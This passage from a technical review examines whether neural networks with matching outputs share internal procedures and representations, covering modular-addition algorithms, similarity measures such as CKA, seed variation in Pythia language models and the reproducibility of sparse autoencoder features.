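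Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concentrate on the first layer of neurons, whereas Zhong and colleagues define the pizza procedure by the pattern of the network's output scores. Two networks could have similar first layers but process the output of those layers differently.

The disagreement about definitions is clearer with a third design, in which networks receive the two input vectors side by side instead of added together. These networks kept both points separate in the first layer and differed strongly from the other designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count them as using the same algorithm, because all the designs get from two points on a circle to the point for their sum. That criterion is very broad, since almost any network that places its inputs on circles and adds correctly would meet it.

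Both views remain in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the clock and the pizza as multiple solutions to the same task but notes the proposed unification. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) also reports both views.

### When two procedures count as the same

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives a general criterion for comparing interpretations, which it defines as simplified descriptions of the steps a network takes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

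Listing all those networks is impossible, so Sun and Toneva developed an approximate test called congruity. They create variants of each of two networks by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's hidden activity is more like its own variant's or the other network's. Congruity is 1 if each is equally likely to be closer, and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

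They tried the test on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on looking for duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity averaged 0.43 between networks that used different sorting procedures, and 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that looked for duplicates. The test detected degrees of similarity between procedures, at least where the procedures were known in advance.

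Sun and Toneva also prove that equivalence is meaningless without a fixed level of detail. If any level is allowed, one can describe each network as a single step that turns inputs into outputs. Any two networks with the same outputs then have the same description, so zero churn would mean the same procedure.

Their theorem helps explain the dispute, although they did not test clocks and pizzas. The clock and the pizza both use several circles to narrow down the answer, so they count as different only if the description includes how a network combines the two points. The clock multiplies their coordinates, and the pizza averages them.

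One way to choose a level of description is to ask which details help predict how a network behaves when it is altered. When all but one circle was removed, the constant-attention network failed on inputs that differed by certain amounts, while the standard network did not. The broader description would not predict this, so the finer distinction is useful even if no trained network is a pure clock.

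### What equal answers leave open

Different procedures can give the same answer on every input, so the answers alone don't determine which procedure produced them. With $p = 59$, both formulas give the correct answer the highest score for every pair, although they combine the two points differently. This follows from the formulas alone, so it holds whichever side is right about trained networks.

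Zhong and colleagues mostly varied the network's design. They mention differences between seeds but did not measure how often the same design produces each procedure when trained with different seeds.

In simpler networks, a new seed may change only which value of $k$ each neuron uses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks with a single hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron ended up with one value of $k$, and their analysis shows that the random starting weights determine which. But with 512 neurons and $p = 23$, the neurons together covered all 11 possible circles, and the same overall pattern appeared in every run.

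Other tasks show larger differences. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms* cites work on counting and addition in which the outcome varied substantially with the seed. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), networks learned to process nested brackets of many types. Most relied on specialised attention in the second layer, but the network from one seed relied on the first layer instead, with comparable accuracy on brackets far apart. This could be a different procedure or the same one in a different layer, and the paper does not establish whether the solution is unique.

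Networks that behave alike on ordinary test data can differ on longer inputs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) trained ten networks per task with different seeds and tested them on sequences of 101 to 150 symbols. The seed affected whether a network still worked at these lengths, and therefore whether the researchers could extract a short program that reproduced its behaviour. Networks trained on modular addition with a fixed $p$ can't be tested on longer inputs in this way.

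Large networks are harder to study because nobody can check every input or write down a complete formula for the output scores. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared ten copies of a small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their seeds. The copies were about equally capable, but the best single attention head (one of 144 units that perform attention) carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one copy and 23.6% in another. The copies evidently divided the work among their heads differently, but a group of heads could still follow the same steps as a single head.

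## Networks with matching outputs and different hidden layers

Researchers disagree about whether networks for modular addition use different procedures, partly because a procedure can be described at several levels of detail. Hidden layers are easier to compare because a layer's response to an input can be recorded as a list of numbers. But networks with very different hidden layers can produce exactly the same output, so a difference between two of these lists is hard to interpret.

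### Two linear networks with identical outputs

The simplest example is a linear network with two layers. It multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden layer $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W_2$ to get the output. Take any matrix $Q$ that has an inverse, and replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The hidden layer changes from $h$ to $Qh$, but the output stays the same:

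$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

For example, let network A have the weights

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Network B results from applying

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives it the weights

$$QW_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

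| Input | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |

If the larger output determines the class, A and B agree on every input, so their churn is zero. But the hidden vectors for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart in A and 18° apart in B.

Most networks apply a ReLU or a similar function between layers, so most choices of $Q$ would change the output. One can still reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, without changing the output.

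### How noise separates the solutions

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes all the weights that give a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. It distinguishes four kinds of solution by which other quantities have the smallest possible sum of squares.

| Solution | Also as small as possible | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
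| Least-squares | The product $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity on the training data plus $W_2$ | Fixed, except for rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | $W_1$ plus $W_2$ | Fixed, except for rotation and reflection |

Braun and colleagues chose a general solution whose hidden activity traced the shape of an elephant, to show how freely hidden activity can vary among such solutions. For each solution type in the last two rows, the training data determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. These similarities can still differ between the two types, even when the networks compute the same function.

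The effect of input noise on the output depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so networks with the same product are equally sensitive to it, even if their hidden layers differ. Adding random noise with variance $s^2$ to each input number gives an expected squared output error of $15s^2$ for both A and B.

Noise in the weights does distinguish them. An error in $W_2$ has a larger effect when hidden activity is high, and an error in $W_1$ has a larger effect when the weights in $W_2$ are large. If every weight has a small independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error in the output is approximately

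$$\sigma^2\left(n\,\overline{\|h\|^2} + \|W_2\|^2\,\overline{\|x\|^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs and the bars denote averages over the inputs. For the four inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), this is $17\sigma^2$ for A and $37\sigma^2$ for B. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise in each layer, the minimum representation-norm solutions are the only ones that minimise this error.

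The proofs cover every solution, whether or not training would find it. In a separate experiment, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST from small starting weights, and its hidden layer reflected the digit classes. They then altered the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any prediction on the training set. So a ReLU network can make the same predictions with a strange hidden layer, but the researchers had to search for this one deliberately.

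Trained networks can be enlarged without changing their outputs, for example by adding neurons with no outgoing connections. In experiments, adding noise to the weights generally harmed the enlarged networks more than the originals. The noise did less damage when the network was enlarged by copying each neuron and halving its outgoing weights than when other methods were used, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

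### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers often compare hidden layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), an index from 0 to 1 of how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. The usual version starts by subtracting each neuron's average activity. It then computes the dot product $S_{ij} = h_i \cdot h_j$ for every pair of inputs in one network, and $S'_{ij}$ in the other. CKA measures how well these two tables match:

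$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij} S'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}'^2}}.$$

For networks A and B and the four inputs above, the sum in the numerator is 28, and the sums of squares are 8 and 188. CKA is therefore $28/\sqrt{8 \cdot 188} = 0.72$, although the outputs are identical.

CKA stays the same when the neurons are reordered, the whole layer is rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled, or a constant is added to a neuron's activity. It can change under other invertible changes of coordinates, such as $Q$, which stretches some directions more than others and so changes the pattern of dot products.

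Other measures, such as canonical correlation analysis, ignore all invertible linear changes and would give A and B a perfect score. One argument for them is that the next layer can undo any such change. Klabunde and colleagues report two objections in their survey. If a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, these measures can rate unrelated layers as identical. Such changes also affect training, even though they don't affect the output.

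### Later layers of graph networks

Klabunde and Lemmerich used CKA to find where retrained graph networks diverge. They trained GCNs and GATs with two to six layers and compared each layer with the same layer in another run. Similarity generally fell from the first layer to the last and varied more between pairs of runs in the later layers. In a few cases, including GCNs on WikiCS and Computers, similarity changed little or rose towards the output.

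They found this puzzling because the first layers were extremely similar despite their random starting weights, so the later layers received similar inputs. One possible explanation is that later layers change more during training. The first layers may also look alike with little training, because a wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the dot products between inputs, so two untrained first layers could already have a high CKA. Comparing untrained networks would show how much of the similarity comes from learning.

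### Digits learned in a different order

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) studied whether differences from early training disappear when two networks later train on the same data. The networks in each pair started with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

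Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps. Their hidden layers still differed by an average of 0.139, calculated as one minus the average CKA of two layers. Churn was 3.06%.

In five more pairs trained for 50,000 steps on the common data, the average difference was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end, though five pairs are too few to establish a real increase. The difference also appeared when the early tasks were upright and rotated versions of the same ten digits. After 50,000 steps, it was 0.155 with a ReLU, which has zero slope for negative inputs, and 0.115 with an activation function that has a small slope there.

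The paired networks had similar average accuracy, but some of their predictions differed. After 10,000 steps, the average error rates across all 20 pairs were 1.40% and 1.52%. Churn could therefore be at most 2.92%, and it was 2.74%. If these figures refer to the same images, the two networks made almost none of the same errors, which would be unusual. Mutlu compared the hidden layers on a subset of 2,000 test images, so churn may have been measured on that subset too. Either way, some of the difference between the hidden layers may reflect a difference in behaviour.

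It is also unclear how much task order itself matters. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit in one weight produced about half of the full churn on MNIST. Mutlu's study has no control pairs that differ only by a change that small, so any early change might have had a similar effect.

To see what the hidden layers still had in common, Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on the last hidden layer of each. The classifiers' accuracies differed by 1.0 percentage points on average with 25 labelled images per digit, and by only 0.09 points with 500. Given enough labels, a linear classifier could therefore identify the digits about equally well from either layer.

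### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's behaviour on every pixel. The activity of each hidden neuron can also be drawn as a picture.

Kumar and colleagues took three networks, which drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple, from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks behind the pictures and gradually made them larger. The researchers converted the three networks to a standard layered design without changing what they computed. They then trained networks of the same design from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the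 pictures.

The evolved and trained networks produced skull images that looked the same, but their hidden neurons showed different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and continued through to the output. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and the left and right sides matched only at the end.

Kumar and colleagues also changed individual weights. In the evolved networks, one weight controlled the height of the skull's mouth, and another moved the apple's stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained networks usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers call the evolved organisation "unified" and "factored", and the trained one "fractured" and "entangled".

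The trained networks might have an orderly structure spread across many neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this by rotating the hidden layers to align with their main directions of variation, but the layers became only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights in random directions and found the same contrast between evolved and trained networks. Ordinary ReLU networks had irregular hidden patterns too.

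This is good evidence that two networks can draw the same picture but respond differently to changed weights. However, the study covers only three pictures, and the contrast rests largely on visual judgement. Evolution and gradient descent also differ much more than two training runs with different seeds do. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find orderly solutions within a narrow range of depths and connection densities.

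### The same information in other coordinates

Two hidden layers can also look different because they combine the same features in different ways. When a network represents more features than it has neurons, each neuron has to respond to several of them, which is called superposition. Suppose a neuron in one network responds equally to features 1 and 2, and a neuron in another responds equally to features 2 and 3. If the features are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the two neurons is only 0.5, even if both networks represent all three features.

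In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested whether similarity scores fall when two networks' neurons mix the same features differently. They trained small networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different seeds represented many of the same features but mixed them differently, so almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

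They then trained a sparse autoencoder for each network to rewrite its hidden activity as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one internal feature. Matching these entries instead of the neurons sharply raised similarity for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered similarity for the networks with 8 neurons, possibly because they had fewer features in common.

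Full-sized image networks with different seeds gave mostly similar results. Scores rose in a late layer of a 50-layer ResNet and in both layers tested in a vision transformer, but fell in a middle layer of the ResNet. Nobody knows the true internal features of these networks, so the autoencoders may have created some of the similarity. Longon and colleagues did not test CKA, which ignores rotations and so may be less affected.

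Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the choice of coordinates explicit by measuring how well one hidden layer can predict the other using a chosen set of transformations. They predict each layer from the other, and the score is the lower of the two shares of variance explained. For networks A and B with the four inputs above, the score is 0.64 if only rotation, reflection and scaling are allowed and 1 if any linear transformation is allowed, and neither value is the single correct one.

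One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Allowing more transformations between layers always raised the similarity score, as the definition requires. In fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the score that allowed rotation and scaling ($R^2 = 0.937$). Two layers can therefore have a CKA below 1 even if they contain exactly the same information in a form that a linear layer could use.

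But allowing too many transformations makes the comparison uninformative, because any two layers that preserve the whole input contain the same information, even if one is untrained. Sun and Toneva's equivalence of procedures had the same problem when the level of detail was not fixed.

Almudévar and Ortega also prove that two layers with the same information about the input can support the same predictions on any task that the input determines. But layers that support the same predictions on one task need not contain the same information. Suppose one hidden layer retains an animal's shape and colour while another retains only its shape. If shape determines the class, both layers are sufficient for classification, but the first can't be worked out from the second because the second lacks colour. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, layers with low similarity often supported nearly the same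 accuracy.

### High similarity with different predictions

Two networks can have a high similarity score and still make different predictions. Swapping the rows of $W_2$ in network A leaves the hidden layer unchanged, so CKA between the original and modified networks is exactly 1. But it also swaps the two outputs, so the predicted class changes for all four inputs and churn is 100%. This is consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's theorem, which concerns what a suitable output layer could predict from the hidden layer, not what the networks actually predict.

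CKA is unsuitable for comparing outputs because it ignores the order of neurons. Klabunde and colleagues point out that such a measure would treat two outputs as equivalent even if they gave 100% probability to different classes.

CKA can also miss a small but important signal. Suppose a hidden layer has two uncorrelated neurons, and the standard deviation of one neuron's activity is ten times the other's. A second network's layer has only the more variable neuron. The CKA between the two layers is 0.99995, but if the class depends on the less variable neuron, only the first network can predict it.

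Two networks can have identical outputs and a CKA of 1 but differ in how robust they are to weight noise. Multiplying $W_1$ in network A by ten and dividing $W_2$ by ten changes neither the outputs nor the CKA score, but it raises the expected error due to weight noise from $17\sigma^2$ to about $200\sigma^2$.

Braun and colleagues found similar problems when they tried to predict one linear network's hidden layer from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended more on the kind of solution each network had learned than on whether the networks computed the same function. Similarity scores can therefore be high for networks that compute different functions and low for networks that compute the same one. The safest inference is that if two networks make clearly different predictions, and their output layers alone can't explain the difference, their hidden layers differ somewhere.

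### New data and further training

Networks A and B will agree on any new data because they compute the same function everywhere, but networks that agree only on the available data may differ on new data. If the second input number is always zero in training, the training error does not depend on the weights attached to it. Two networks could then have identical hidden-layer values and outputs on all the training data but give different answers for the input (0, 1). Noise in the second input number would also affect them differently. Churn and CKA can detect this difference only if they are measured on inputs whose second number varies.

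Further training can make even A and B give different outputs. Suppose the correct output for (1, 0) changes from (2, 1) to (2, 2), and both networks take one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1. In A, the output for (0, 1) stays at (1, 3). In B, it changes to (1, 3.3), although the step did not use that input.

This happens because updating $W_2$ to fit one input changes the output for another in proportion to the dot product of their hidden vectors. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), this product is 0 in A and 3 in B. Rotating a hidden layer leaves all these products unchanged, so a rotated linear network would behave the same way under plain gradient descent. This is a good reason for CKA to ignore rotations but not all invertible changes. It doesn't justify ignoring scale, which affects further training and sensitivity to weight noise.

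Catastrophic forgetting occurs when new training damages what a network has already learned. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests for it in the picture-drawing networks by training them on one rectangular region at a time and measuring the error on the rest of the picture. The evolved networks, with their orderly hidden layers, forgot less. However, training could change only their original connections, not the ones added during conversion to a layered design, and having fewer adjustable weights may explain part of the advantage.

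## Language models trained from different seeds

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words and word fragments. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Churn between two language models is therefore the share of positions where their most probable next tokens differ.

Two models with low churn can still write different texts. Suppose both always write their most probable token, and these tokens differ at 5% of positions. If the disagreements are independent, the chance that both models write the same 50 tokens is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. After the first difference, the models are continuing different texts, so a fair comparison requires giving both the same fixed text.

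### Distributions, answers and random sampling

Churn ignores all but the top token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full distributions $p$ and $q$ of two models:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $s$. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. With two tokens, $p = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $q = (0.6, 0.4)$, the divergence is

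$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} = 0.230 - 0.139 = 0.09.$$

Swapping the models gives a divergence of 0.10, because the measure is not symmetric. Both models give the first token the highest probability, so there is no churn at this position. Distributions of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) would count as churn because their top tokens differ, but their divergence is only 0.0008.

A third comparison counts changed answers on a multiple-choice benchmark. Two models can pick the same option by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

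$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

If both models choose each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%. A kappa of 0.5 then means they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions, so churn is 37.5%.

Random sampling is a separate source of variation. Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the model's distribution, so one unchanged model can answer the same question differently twice. Comparing the probabilities directly avoids this problem. A study that uses sampled answers needs a baseline for how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. For example, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) labelled a model's ability on each question from five attempts, before and after further training. The labels differed on 4.5% of questions, but labels from two sets of five attempts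 by the unchanged model would have differed on about 5.4%, so sampling alone could explain all the measured churn.

### Fifty training runs

Few groups can afford to train a language model many times, so van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, for others to study. Together with the five original runs, these provide ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 143,000 steps, covers about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, and includes 154 saved checkpoints. The seed changes the starting weights and the order of the documents. Because the software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, the sequences also differ between runs.

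Models of the same size had similar average accuracy across seeds, but their individual answers differed. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original run. Agreement, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect the early peak occurred because all the models favoured the same wrong answers.

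Two of the ten training runs for the 410-million-parameter model (seeds 3 and 4) were outliers. Their training loss rose suddenly at some points, and their final accuracy was unusually low.

### Four phases of training

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used these runs to measure KL divergence between seeds during training. They compared five seeds at each size on 4,662 tokens of text the models had not trained on, and found that the divergence changed in four phases.

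| Phase | Steps | Tokens seen by the end | Divergence between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0–16 | 34 million | Hardly changes | All tokens about equally probable |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | 0.5 billion | Falls steeply | Follow how common each token is, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | 4 billion | Rises steeply | Begin to depend on context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | 300 billion | Falls slowly in larger models | Make more use of distant context |

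In the third phase, the models grew less alike even though each kept getting better at predicting the text. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two contexts with two possible tokens each, and both models start by giving the correct token a probability of 0.5. Model A learns the first context and raises that probability to 0.9, while model B does the same for the second context. The average loss of each model falls from 0.69 to 0.40, but the average divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.44. Once both models have learned both contexts equally well, the divergence returns to 0.

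The larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged at all and finished with about the same divergence as they had at the start. They could still have learned something in common, because the distributions are similar before training only in that they are all nearly flat. Random noise determines the top token at that point, so churn would be close to 100%, and it would be much lower at the end of training.

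The average for the largest size, 410 million parameters, may understate how alike ordinary runs of that size are. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 is one of the outliers at that size. It is in four of the ten pairs.

The last phase starts when induction heads appear. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. But the learning rate also peaks around step 2,000 and then declines, which could let the models settle. They acknowledge that the learning rate may affect the early phases. The learning rate can't explain everything, since models of the three smallest sizes were trained with the same learning rates but diverged in different patterns.

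### Frequent and rare tokens

The average hides large differences between tokens. During the third phase, the models' predictions stayed fairly similar where the next token was common, but diverged sharply where it was rare. For rare tokens, divergence was higher after training than before it. Predictions of function words such as "the" and "of" also converged more than those of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are common, but frequency still had an effect in a regression that controlled for part of speech.

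Divergence for individual tokens ranged from 0.013 for "ptions" (as in "descriptions") to 2.87 for "LEY". Values in the middle of the range were about 0.41. If these figures use natural logarithms, tokens drawn from one model are typically 1.5 times as probable under that model as under the other at a divergence of 0.41, and about 18 times as probable at 2.87.

Rare tokens probably vary more because each model has few examples to learn them from. Similarly, Jiang, Baek and Kolter found that image networks are more likely to share internal features that appear in many images.

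### Sparse autoencoders

To find out whether models with similar predictions also have the same internal features, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, as Longon and colleagues did for image networks. The encoder turns a hidden vector $h$ into the longer, mostly inactive list $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

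The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in the common TopK version, keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate internal feature, such as one for percent signs or adverbs of frequency. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the hidden layer.

An autoencoder also starts from random weights, so it has its own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed that seed and kept the language model, the data and its order the same. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other autoencoder. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features.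 For autoencoders with 131,072 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Features without a partner were often meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the most similar feature in the second autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others.

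Smaller autoencoders are more repeatable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders of three sizes, with two seeds per size, on a Gemini model that turns whole texts into vectors. They matched decoder directions at the same 0.7 threshold.

| Features in the autoencoder | Features matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
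| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Peng and colleagues propose that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, beginning with the most common. The falling share of matched features is compatible with this theory, because the number of matches keeps rising. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 features added 14,292 matches, about one for every two features added. In the largest autoencoders, 64 features could be active at a time instead of 32, which may have lowered their share, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when more features could be active.

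The number of repeatable features does not always grow this well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, on the language model Gemma 3 4B. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred across seeds. In most of the settings tested, more than half of the recurring features corresponded to single neurons in the original model.

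### Which features recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when four times as many were removed.

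Unstable features may be different descriptions of the same information. Any two non-parallel axes can describe every point in a plane, so two autoencoders can learn different axes without losing information. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different seeds also spanned much the same part of the hidden space. This fits the explanation, though it doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

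In an older design that penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features, 81% of the features were stable, but this design reconstructed the hidden layer less accurately. Longer training increased stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### Why this confounds comparisons between models

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on a single language model and found that 42% of their features matched. A 42% match between autoencoders trained on two different models would therefore not show that the models differ in the other 58%. Peng and colleagues compared Gemini with Nemotron, an embedding model from another developer, and found that about 11,000 of 131,072 features were strongly correlated. This result is hard to interpret because there is no corresponding figure for two autoencoders of that size trained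 on one of the models.

Using the same autoencoder seed for both models can cause the opposite error. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared language models before and after pruning, which removes some of their weights. With light pruning, 50% to 80% of the features matched. When autoencoders were trained on the same model from two different seeds, fewer than 4% matched. The paper uses this figure as a baseline, which the pruned models far exceed. But the autoencoders for the original and pruned models shared a seed, while those in the baseline didn't, so much of the difference may come from the shared starting weights.

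A better baseline is the match between two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds, provided the comparison between models also uses different autoencoder seeds. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports this baseline for features matched by when they are active. The typical correlation was 0.77 between two seeds on a Qwen3 model and 0.45 between different models. The 0.77 comes from a single pair of autoencoders, but the gap suggests that the models differ by more than autoencoder seeds can explain.

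### One autoencoder on nine models

Another solution is to apply the same autoencoder to both models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) did this with nine seeds of Pythia-70m. An autoencoder trained on the first model failed on the others. In the later layers, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activity. McCann then rotated each model's activity to align it with the first model's, a kind of coordinate change that CKA ignores. After the rotation, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

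McCann concludes that the models have the same features in different coordinates, but good reconstruction is weak evidence for this. In a smaller experiment with networks trained on sequences of brackets, an autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the real activity but contained none of the network's features.

Checking whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models is more informative. In Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.08 in every layer before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. After the rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. A rotation therefore explains part of the difference between seeds but leaves much of it unexplained.

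One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the others. When each model had its own autoencoder, about 99% of the features in the middle layers had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5 without any rotation, and the average best match was above 0.9. If the models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would typically be about 0.16. This result could occur if the autoencoders started from the same weights and kept much of them during training, as may have happened in the pruning study.

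McCann also tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden activity to change its output. One way to make such a vector is to subtract the model's average activity on negative sentences from its average on positive ones. Three steering vectors from one Pythia model changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's, measured by KL divergence. McCann calls this an inverted effect, but KL divergence measures only the size of a change, so the vectors may just have disrupted the other models. McCann didn't rotate the vectors in this test, so it doesn't show that rotating them would restore the intended effect.

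The bracket networks provide clearer evidence that networks with similar outputs can differ internally. Three of four networks had a KL divergence below 0.0001 from a reference network. McCann aligned their weights as closely as possible and then removed ten components one at a time. The resulting losses correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in the reference network.

Language models trained from different seeds look more alike in broader comparisons. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the attention heads of four small models respond to different tokens. It found very similar large-scale patterns across seeds, along with some differences it could not explain.

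### From small models to large ones

Developers rarely train a frontier model twice with only the seed changed, so the direct evidence comes from much smaller models. The largest PolyPythias have 410 million parameters. van der Wal and colleagues mention another group's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the checkpoints are not public. The autoencoder studies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B used larger models, but each examined only one trained model, so they can't show how a new pretraining run would differ.

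Larger models reconverge faster, which suggests that the predictions of frontier models might depend less on the seed. However, this trend covers only a 30-fold range of model sizes and only predictions, not internal features. McCann compared internal features at only one size of Pythia, so that comparison doesn't show how the effect of the seed on features changes with model size. McCann leaves the test on models above 10 billion parameters open.

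Comparing released versions of the same large model is a poor substitute for retraining it. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly models distribute attention over the tokens of a text. Agreement averaged 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but 0.82 between Pythia models of the same size trained from different seeds. The Pythia pairs were tested on longer texts, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, models that share a pretraining run probably resemble each other more than models from separate runs do.

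## Training models to agree with each other

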